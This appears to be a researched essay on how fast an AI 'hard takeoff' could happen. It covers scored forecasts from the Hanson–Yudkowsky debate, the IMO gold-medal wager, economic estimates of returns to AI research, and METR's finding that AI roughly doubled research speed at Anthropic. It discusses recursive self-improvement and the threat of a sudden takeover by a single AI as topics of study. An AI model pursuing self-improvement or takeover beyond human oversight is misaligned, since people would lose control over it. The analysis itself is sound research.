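Byrnes objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for his opponents. The law of conservation of energy doesn't tell us how quickly tritium decays, but that doesn't mean it makes every rate equally likely. A physicist would estimate the rate from other knowledge. Similarly, Byrnes's theory of takeoff is about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and he would estimate the revenue of today's AI from its markets. Translation alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had used poor machine translation since the 1990s, so he thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars.

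Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must still think ordinary AI won't transform the world first. That belief must become less likely at some point as AI revenue grows, even if nearly all of the drop comes between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. This seems right, but it is weaker than his original claim. Byrnes can fairly say that the first billion dollars didn't change his view, as long as he says in advance what amount would.

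The example also depends on there being only two theories. Suppose Carol thinks the world won't end at all, and we start by giving all three people an equal chance of being right. After nine uneventful tenths, Alice and Carol each have a 48 percent chance and Bob has 5 percent. The quiet period is evidence against Bob, but it gives no reason to prefer a slow takeoff to none. A fourth person who expected a sudden end between 0.9 and 1 would have gained as much as Alice. An uneventful rise in AI revenue is therefore evidence against a hard takeoff that starts from obscure, unprofitable systems, but not against one that starts after AI has spread through the economy.

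The near-term danger can rise even as Bob becomes less likely to be right. With only Alice and Bob, the chance that the world ends in the first twentieth of the period is 2.5 percent. After nine tenths of the period have passed safely, Bob has only a 9 percent chance of being right, but if he is right, the world has an even chance of ending in the next twentieth. The chance that it ends then is therefore 4.5 percent, nearly twice what it was for the first twentieth.

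### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate contained many side predictions about how AI would develop. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn scored them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. To avoid picking convenient examples, 1a3orn used only a 700-page collection of the two men's posts and later arguments up to 2013, and considered only predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived. 1a3orn then asked whose views would have left a believer more surprised by what happened. In the table, Yudkowsky leans towards each claim and Hanson against it.

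| Claim | 1a3orn's verdict | How it bears on a hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Hardly at all |
| AI will arrive before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | Slightly, since programs are easier to improve than copies of brains |
| AIs will struggle to share what they have learned | Hanson | Easy sharing makes it harder for one project to pull ahead |
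| Improvements to one AI won't help other projects much | Hanson | Easy copying also keeps projects close together |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | A project that needs huge data centres is slower to expand and easier to notice |
| The right design matters more than human knowledge | Hard to call | AI that needs little human knowledge can advance without waiting for people |
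| A few insights and a simple design will be enough | Depends on the reading | One late insight could cause a jump |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though a reader who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. Hanson's best prediction was that AI designs would become more alike. He based it on a pattern economists had seen in other industries, where new technologies usually start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a few that work. Yudkowsky had expected incompatible designs to keep improvements inside each project. Most of the field later adopted neural networks, and largely one kind, the transformer.

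Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about computing power. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before. A reply under the scorecard estimates that from 2012 to 2020, better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result 44-fold (about five and a half doublings), while the computing used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold (more than thirteen doublings).

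Commenters disputed several verdicts. One would have judged Yudkowsky right about knowledge sharing, because companies mostly train new language models from scratch and can't simply transfer what one has learned to another. Others replied that researchers can connect a trained image model to a trained language model with relatively little computation, and can average two models that began from the same training. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had meant improvements an AI makes to its own thinking, which in a neural network are changes to its internal numbers and so are nearly useless to a different network. Both sides are partly right, because methods spread easily between companies, as Hanson expected, but a trained model's internal numbers spread much less easily unless someone steals or publishes them.

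A commenter asked whether researchers in 2008 would have found a shipment of modern chips more useful than the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. 1a3orn, like the commenter, would probably choose the paper, but still held that nothing important had worked without large amounts of computing power.

Of the five predictions that 1a3orn found fairly easy to call, Hanson won three and Yudkowsky won two. That is too few to infer much about either man's general judgement. If both had guessed at random, Hanson would have had a 50% chance of winning at least three. The two verdicts on sharing are also closely related, and if both went to Yudkowsky, as some commenters would prefer, he would lead four to one.

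Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the evidence supported his view more than Hanson's. Part of his evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Within days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. Hanson called this very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much human knowledge. According to 1a3orn, later systems for the more complicated games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started, and language models depend on it heavily. 1a3orn therefore thought that AlphaGo Zero didn't favor either man's view.

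Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3. He said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many different areas, and that reality had gone even further towards simple, general systems than Yudkowsky had argued. He recalled pointing out to Hanson that people design cars without having a part of the brain for car design. 1a3orn searched the collection for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky had said there that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but he hadn't clearly said that its design would be simple. GPT-3 was probably more surprising on Hanson's view, given his enthusiasm for Cyc. But the missing passage shows why it helps to have predictions in writing, since people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were.

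These predictions bear mainly on where a hard takeoff would start. None concerns what happens once AI does most AI research, the stage at which the two men disagreed most about speed. If strong AI needs enormous data centres, and rivals can copy one another's methods, a program in a basement is unlikely to overtake the world within a week. But a company that already owns the data centre can run any better algorithm its AI finds on that hardware the same day. Yudkowsky's error about computing power therefore undermines his picture of where a hard takeoff would start more than his reasons for expecting one.

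### The Olympiad wager

Christiano wanted a cleaner test, and in late 2021 he offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology. They had trouble finding a suitable question. Yudkowsky suggested events that he thought more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as the world economy doubling in four years before AI ends the world. Christiano was willing, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was close. They also judged new results as they appeared. Yudkowsky credited Christiano with an "iota" of evidence from one result, and two weeks later they discussed EfficientZero, a system for learning Atari games, which Yudkowsky thought might falsify Christiano's view of modern AI. These judgments are weak evidence, because neither had said beforehand which results would count.

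Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best school pupils from each country try to solve six hard problems. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

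Christiano said in advance how an AI winning a gold medal would change his mind. Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, trust in Christiano relative to Yudkowsky would rise by only about a tenth, since Christiano had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84. A win would also lead Christiano to raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the slow, smooth growth of AI models.

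In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had reached that standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president confirming its score of 35 points out of 42. About 8 percent of the human contestants win gold. OpenAI had announced its own result days earlier. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. The software developer Simon Willison noted that both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which the organisers intend to be the hardest.

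Even this wager had an ambiguous deadline. Before the result, in the discussion of the online betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had to explain that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes said "by the end of 2025" and sometimes "before the 2025 Olympiad". He eventually confirmed that the market should pay out for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had won, though the 2025 contest did not contradict Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem.

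The result is evidence that Christiano had underestimated AI, but much weaker evidence about takeoff speed. Christiano wrote beforehand that the wager mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. People had invested little in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and under his theory jumps occur mainly in neglected fields. He also planned to change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened. One commenter believed most people working on neural networks would have given gold an even higher chance than Yudkowsky did. If so, many people with no theory of takeoff earned as much credit as he did.

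Anyone following the field in 2025 could also see the medal coming. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at about this level. Two months before the medal, Google had announced that its system could solve a medium-hard problem from that year's United States olympiad. Gold came sooner than Christiano had expected in 2021, but a forecaster can be wrong about the date of an achievement and still be right that progress towards it will be gradual.

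Christiano's update is unlikely to settle the larger dispute, even among people who accept it in full. Going from 30 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The same factor would raise a 10 percent estimate to 21 percent, and a 1 percent estimate to just over 2 percent. It would take several more surprises of this kind, on questions closer to takeoff, to bring those estimates close together.

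### Does a forecaster's record still matter?

When readers can check a whole argument themselves, the forecaster's record adds nothing. This is nearly true of Ord's theorem about generation times, because anyone who knows some mathematics can follow it.

Most arguments about takeoff also contain judgements that readers can't check from the text alone, such as how strong an effect will be or whether the argument leaves out something important. The author's record on similar judgements is relevant to these. Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing power AI would need, so his readers have reason to check closely any step in his argument that treats computing power as easy to get. Christiano underestimated how quickly AI would master competition mathematics, which is a reason to allow for faster progress than he expects. Hanson's support for Cyc is much weaker evidence about his knowledge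 of economic growth. Readers can use a record in this way to find where an argument most needs checking, without deferring to anyone.

An overall ranking of forecasters would be less useful and much harder to get. It takes well over a hundred independent yes-or-no predictions to tell reliably whether someone is right 60 percent of the time or just guessing, and these three men have made only a handful that anyone can score. 1a3orn suggests ignoring people who claim a great record without pointing to specific predictions.

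A record on near-term questions also supports a theory of takeoff only if the theory helped to produce the predictions. Yudkowsky has said that he, like Christiano, mostly extends existing trends when forecasting the next few years. If so, ordinary progress doesn't count heavily against his theory, but it isn't evidence for it either. To count GPT-3 or the Olympiad medal as evidence for a hard takeoff, he has to explain why his theory made them more likely and accept that steady progress elsewhere can count against it.

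## Which parts of the case need measurement, and what has been measured?

How hard a takeoff would be depends on several numbers that nobody can work out by reasoning. One is r, the returns to research, which determines whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down in the growth model. Another is how far AI labour can replace computing power, because a company can copy an AI researcher much faster than it can build a data centre. A third is the generation time, because even strong feedback is slow if each round takes months. Researchers have estimated r and the value of extra labour from past data, and in 2026 METR and the AI companies published direct evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research.

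### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Much of the evidence behind Thorstad's comparison of research to fishing comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they compared research effort with the growth it produced in several industries, and found that researchers were becoming less productive in every case they studied. Thorstad's figure for Moore's law, an eighteenfold rise in research effort, comes from their paper.

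But these findings don't settle whether r is above 1. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chips was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the four economists found that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. If income grows by 2 percent a year, it rises by about 29 percent in 13 years, which is a little over a third of a doubling, so r is below 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but AI researchers with the chip industry's returns would make sharply accelerating progress, while with the whole economy's returns their progress would slow down.

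Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's March 2025 analysis for Forethought gathered equivalent figures for AI software, estimating how long it takes to halve the computing needed for a given result. The halving time was about 16 months for training image recognition systems, four to six months for translation, and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, the best estimate was eight months, with a range of five to 14. The language model estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, which often improve results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. The cost of running a language model of a given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Eth and Davidson settled on six months as a compromise.

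They then compared this rate with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which means r is probably above 1. This conclusion is sensitive to software's doubling time. Suppose research effort doubles every year. Then r is 2 if software doubles every six months, but it could be anywhere from 0.86 to 2.4 across the range of estimates for language models.

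Past rates may also be a poor guide if AI moves to a new kind of design, as Byrnes expects. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general that found that, for large problems, nearly half of all types of algorithm had barely improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

### An estimate from OpenAI's growth

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated r in two ways. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models were all above 1. But the uncertainty was very large, and the estimates fell on both sides of the threshold.

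Their other method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. If software has been improving at a steady rate, r is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Research effort depends on both compute and staff, so they combined the two with a weight, w, for compute:

**r = software growth / (w × compute growth + (1 − w) × staff growth)**

They put software growth at 1.1, compute growth at 1.3 and staff growth at 0.85. These are continuous growth rates, so software became about 3 times as efficient each year, compute grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. For w they used compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about a billion dollars for research compute and 700 million for salaries, which gives a share of 0.59. A more careful count gave about 0.75, and they took the average, 0.67. The result is:

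**r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96**

This is so close to 1 that a small error in any input could move it to the other side. If software efficiency doubled every six months, as Eth and Davidson assumed, r would be about 1.2.

But this figure is for a company whose compute is growing quickly. In an explosion driven by software alone, compute stays fixed and only labour grows. Since labour has a weight of only 0.33, the relevant returns are about a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Using Eth and Davidson's faster rate of software progress raises this only to about 0.4. The returns would reach 1, with the same growth in staff and compute, only if software became more than thirty times as efficient every year.

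An r of 0.32 rules out an explosion in this model, but not a rapid burst. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.6 times as long as the last. If the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes a month, software would become sixteen times as efficient in less than ten months, which is four doublings. Ten doublings would take about 18 years. Whether the burst amounts to a hard takeoff depends on how much more capable AI becomes in the first few doublings.

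### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho and Whitfill don't much trust their own numbers. Advances in one area of AI often come from another. The transformer, for instance, relies on a technique from computer vision. Counting only papers about language leaves out this work, and counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out what the company learns from universities. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth of research effort and raise r. Their measure of software progress is an average over several years, so it would not show any recent acceleration.

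They also have doubts about the growth model. Jones designed it for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, although real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Like Ord, they note that the model describes more AIs, not smarter ones, and unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little.

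They conclude that conceptual arguments, theoretical models and statistics have already provided much of what they can with the existing data, and that experiments would now teach us more. They propose three:

- **Separate data from algorithms.** Researchers could control which data and which algorithms go into each training run. If most software progress turned out to come from better data, an explosion would look less likely.
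- **Vary compute at random.** A company could give its researchers different compute budgets by lot and count how many useful improvements each group finds. If a tenth of the compute produced nearly as many, compute would be a weak bottleneck.
- **Test small discoveries at large scale.** If methods that work in small training runs usually work in big ones, AI researchers could learn a lot without expensive experiments.

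The proposal is sensible, but it has limits that Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Only a few companies can afford to test a method at the largest scale, and people may interpret good data with the wrong model. A trial with human researchers also can't show what millions of AI researchers would do with the same budget. One reader suggested studying the remaining obstacles to automating research instead, such as how much data AI needs to learn a new task. That would help predict when AI can do all the work, but not how the pace of progress would change afterwards.

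METR's work shows what can go wrong when measuring how much AI helps programmers. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it made them faster. That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data suggesting that AI did speed developers up, but by then so many were opting out that the trial had become unreliable. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial will understate its benefits.

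### Can more AI researchers make up for fixed compute?

Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.32 assumes that extra labour always helps, though less and less. Many economists use a formula in which the benefits of one input can run out completely:

**Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is the amount of research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight α (alpha) sets the relative importance of compute and labour, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, they are complements, like ovens and bakers. A bakery with one oven produces more with a second baker and perhaps a third, but a hundredth adds nothing.

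In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson works through an example with equal weights and ρ = −0.2. As labour grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. So without more compute, a company's software can't improve more than 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers it has and however clever they are. The table shows how quickly progress approaches the ceiling for different values of ρ.

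| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that bottlenecks could stop a software explosion early. According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

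A ceiling on speed doesn't by itself rule out a hard takeoff. Suppose software efficiency currently doubles every six months, unlimited AI labour immediately raises the pace to the ceiling, and each doubling then takes twice as long as the last because ideas get harder to find. If the ceiling is 32 times the current pace (ρ = −0.2), the first doubling takes less than six days, and software becomes 32 times as efficient in about six months. If it is 5.7 times (ρ = −0.4), the same gain takes nearly three years. This difference in ρ could therefore decide whether governments have time to react.

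Davidson thinks both values are probably too low for AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, companies find new ways of working that make better use of whatever they have plenty of, and AI researchers might do this within weeks. They could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options.

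One critic shows that the formula gives strange results in extreme cases. In one example, AI companies have their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. The formula treats labour and compute alike, so with ρ = −0.5 and equal weights, it implies that even unlimited computing power would make progress only four times as fast. In another example, a single slow researcher called Bob does all the world's AI research. The formula then implies that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only four times as fast as Bob does alone.

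Davidson replied that equal weights assume neither input is already a bottleneck. That is reasonable for today's companies, which pay a great deal for both researchers and chips. In the abacus world, compute would obviously be scarce, so equal weights would be wrong. This answers the example, but the critic also cited historical evidence. Over about 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by some eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should by now be such a severe bottleneck that more compute would hardly help, yet companies keep buying more. Davidson agreed that this was a good reason to reject low values of ρ in the simple formula.

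### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable compute is at AI companies. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures the strength of this response and is related to ρ by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but if it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough to avoid one.

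Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, so a software explosion could continue without more compute if the returns to research were high enough. They then tried a model in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, so each experiment needs more compute as those AI models grow. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is about −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run more large experiments.

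Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The two models explain this differently. In the baseline model, companies were replacing people with machines that cost less. In the other, they needed the extra compute just to keep testing ideas on ever larger AI models. If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves.

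The data are too weak to choose between the models, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also explains much of the second model's good fit, since training compute appears on both sides of the equation. They report similar results when they vary their methods, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

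History gives some reason to doubt the second model. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed. A commenter answered that the number of experiments need not have fallen for a single company. One that spends 100 million dollars on a model instead of one million can also spend 50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. Ho and Whitfill's scaling experiment could help by showing how small an experiment can be and still give useful results.

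None of these estimates measures generation time. A company can double its average rate of progress by making each generation's improvement twice as large or by releasing generations twice as often, but only shorter generations bring a takeoff closer to the speeds Yudkowsky described. AI companies know when each training run began and ended, so they could report generation times directly, as Ord recommends.

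### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

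Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

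METR guessed, without measuring it, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the speed of progress, and progress would otherwise have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes also mattered in late 2025. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

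Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to the dispute over compute.

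Access to private information did make a difference. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at the Mythos model. That reading is much harder to defend once unreleased models are included. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold for accelerating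 research.

The evidence for acceleration at Anthropic is therefore fairly good, though the size of the acceleration is uncertain. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because r depends on inputs as well as results. Suppose software efficiency and research effort both used to triple every year, so r was 1. If AI labour then makes research effort grow ninefold a year, and software efficiency also grows ninefold, progress is twice as fast but r is still 1. To estimate r from METR's finding, we would need to know how much research the AI systems added and how much of the rise in test scores came from software.

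A hard takeoff would also require much faster research. To fit a decade of progress at the old pace into a month, research would have to go 120 times as fast as before, nearly six doublings beyond the one METR observed. If the pace doubled once a year, that would take until about 2032. If each doubling came sooner than the last, it could happen much earlier, but we can't tell which is more likely by comparing two periods. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even if AI does take over all of the research by then, how much faster it goes will still depend on returns, compute and generation time.

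### Do better scores mean better research?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but running an AI laboratory also involves choosing which questions to work on. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the tests behind the estimate have answers a computer can check, and that companies train their models on this kind of task. He describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer questions taken from human papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. The people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents built workable experimental setups but did very badly otherwise, because they kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

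This is good evidence that those agents couldn't run a research programme alone. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because people at Anthropic can choose the questions while AI does more of the remaining work. But it suggests that human judgement could become the bottleneck, like the slow part of the computation in Thorstad's example. Progress in removing that bottleneck would be better evidence about an explosion than another rise in programming scores.

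*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, makes a related distinction between an AI agent and the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and selects which to keep. An agent can keep getting better at its tasks while the improver stays the same. Self-improvement is recursive in the survey's sense only if the improver gets better too. One could measure this by giving successive AI models the same small system to improve, with the same compute and deadline, and comparing how much each improves it.

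Other common measures are even less direct. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company adopted. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined how such figures relate to research speed when other work is the bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't do, free and instant code would at most double their output. A much larger rise in the amount of code would then mean that they were writing less valuable code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers several stages of research, including how much its staff use AI agents, how many experiments they run and how its models score on a capability index. Comparing these stages is more useful than looking at any one of them, because if the number of experiments rose sharply but capability improved no faster, that would suggest diminishing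 returns.

### Google's finding and Naam's doubts

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the full AI research process. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that by the end of November, Google was crediting recursive self-improvement for Gemini's advances, and AI agents already controlled part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models.

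The later statement may reflect newer models than the October report covered, but both can also be true of the same period. If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping the same pace of progress takes more and more research, so AI may be doing a large and growing share of that research without speeding up progress.

Google's October finding is evidence against the view that automating some parts of AI research is enough to noticeably speed up the whole. It is weaker evidence against a hard takeoff, because people were still doing part of the work and the largest effects might come only once they are no longer needed. Google also assessed its own work, whereas METR assessed Anthropic from outside, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the two results reflects a real difference between the companies.

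In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam makes the sceptical case in more detail. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like r, with a threshold of 1, his estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, below Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 with fixed compute. He argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep progress at the same pace, and that better AI may be needed just to stop it from slowing. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

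Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report six weeks later weakens this claim, since progress at Anthropic had apparently doubled in speed, but a single doubling is far less than a runaway process. His estimate of the feedback's strength is harder to refute, because AI could double the pace of research and still produce too little new progress to keep the acceleration going. The estimate depends on returns staying about the same as AI gets smarter, and Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

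Those data may be getting harder to collect. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, as happened with MMLU, their scores can hardly rise. Writing harder tests takes time, and so does measuring how long skilled people need to complete them. If AI progress accelerated sharply, evaluators would have less time to build each new test, even though they would need new tests most then.

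## How much confidence can argument alone support?

Evaluators can measure how fast AI is improving now, but nobody has seen a hard takeoff, so forecasting one requires an argument that goes beyond those measurements. That argument may contain a mistake even when every step looks right. A forecaster therefore has to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong, which often matters more than what it implies.

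### Allowing for a flaw

Toby Ord worked on this problem long before he wrote about intelligence explosions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to believe when a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability is:

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

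X is the event, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hard takeoff is 90 percent likely if a certain argument is sound, and 5 percent likely, for some other reason, if it isn't. If the argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound, the overall probability of a hard takeoff is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.305, or about 31 percent. The table shows how this probability changes when one of the numbers changes.

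| Change to the example | Chance of a hard takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| A sound argument makes a takeoff certain | 0.34 |
| The chance of a takeoff without the argument is 10 percent | 0.34 |
| The argument has a 60 percent chance of being sound | 0.56 |
| The argument has a 10 percent chance of being sound | 0.14 |

The total probability depends mostly on the chance that the argument is sound. Doubling that chance adds about 25 percentage points, while making the argument's conclusion more certain adds only three. But for someone who thinks the argument almost certainly fails, the 5 percent chance from other causes matters most. If the argument has only a 2 percent chance of being sound, the total is just under 7 percent, and nearly three quarters of that comes from those other causes.

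Ord and his co-authors were mainly concerned with particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from an American collider below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the limit it put on the risk. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. After correcting for this, the researchers still estimated that the risk was tiny.

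Doubt about an argument raises a very low probability based on it and, as Ord and colleagues point out, lowers a very high one. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Suppose an argument makes something 99.9 percent likely, but there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the odds are even. The probability then falls to 95 percent. Hanson puts the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1 percent, which also requires great confidence. If a sound argument would make that takeover 90 percent likely, he has to be almost 99 percent sure that the argument is unsound.

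"Probing the Improbable" (2008) recommends asking separately about an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Mathematicians can check the calculations in Ord's growth equations, so little doubt remains there. Evidence from several industries supports the theory that research gets harder as easy ideas run out. Most of the doubt is about the model, which assumes that AI researchers can replace human ones and leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. The 2008 paper also shows how easily a plausible account can be wrong. It attributes Kelvin's underestimate of the Earth's age to his not knowing about radioactivity, but that explains little of his error.

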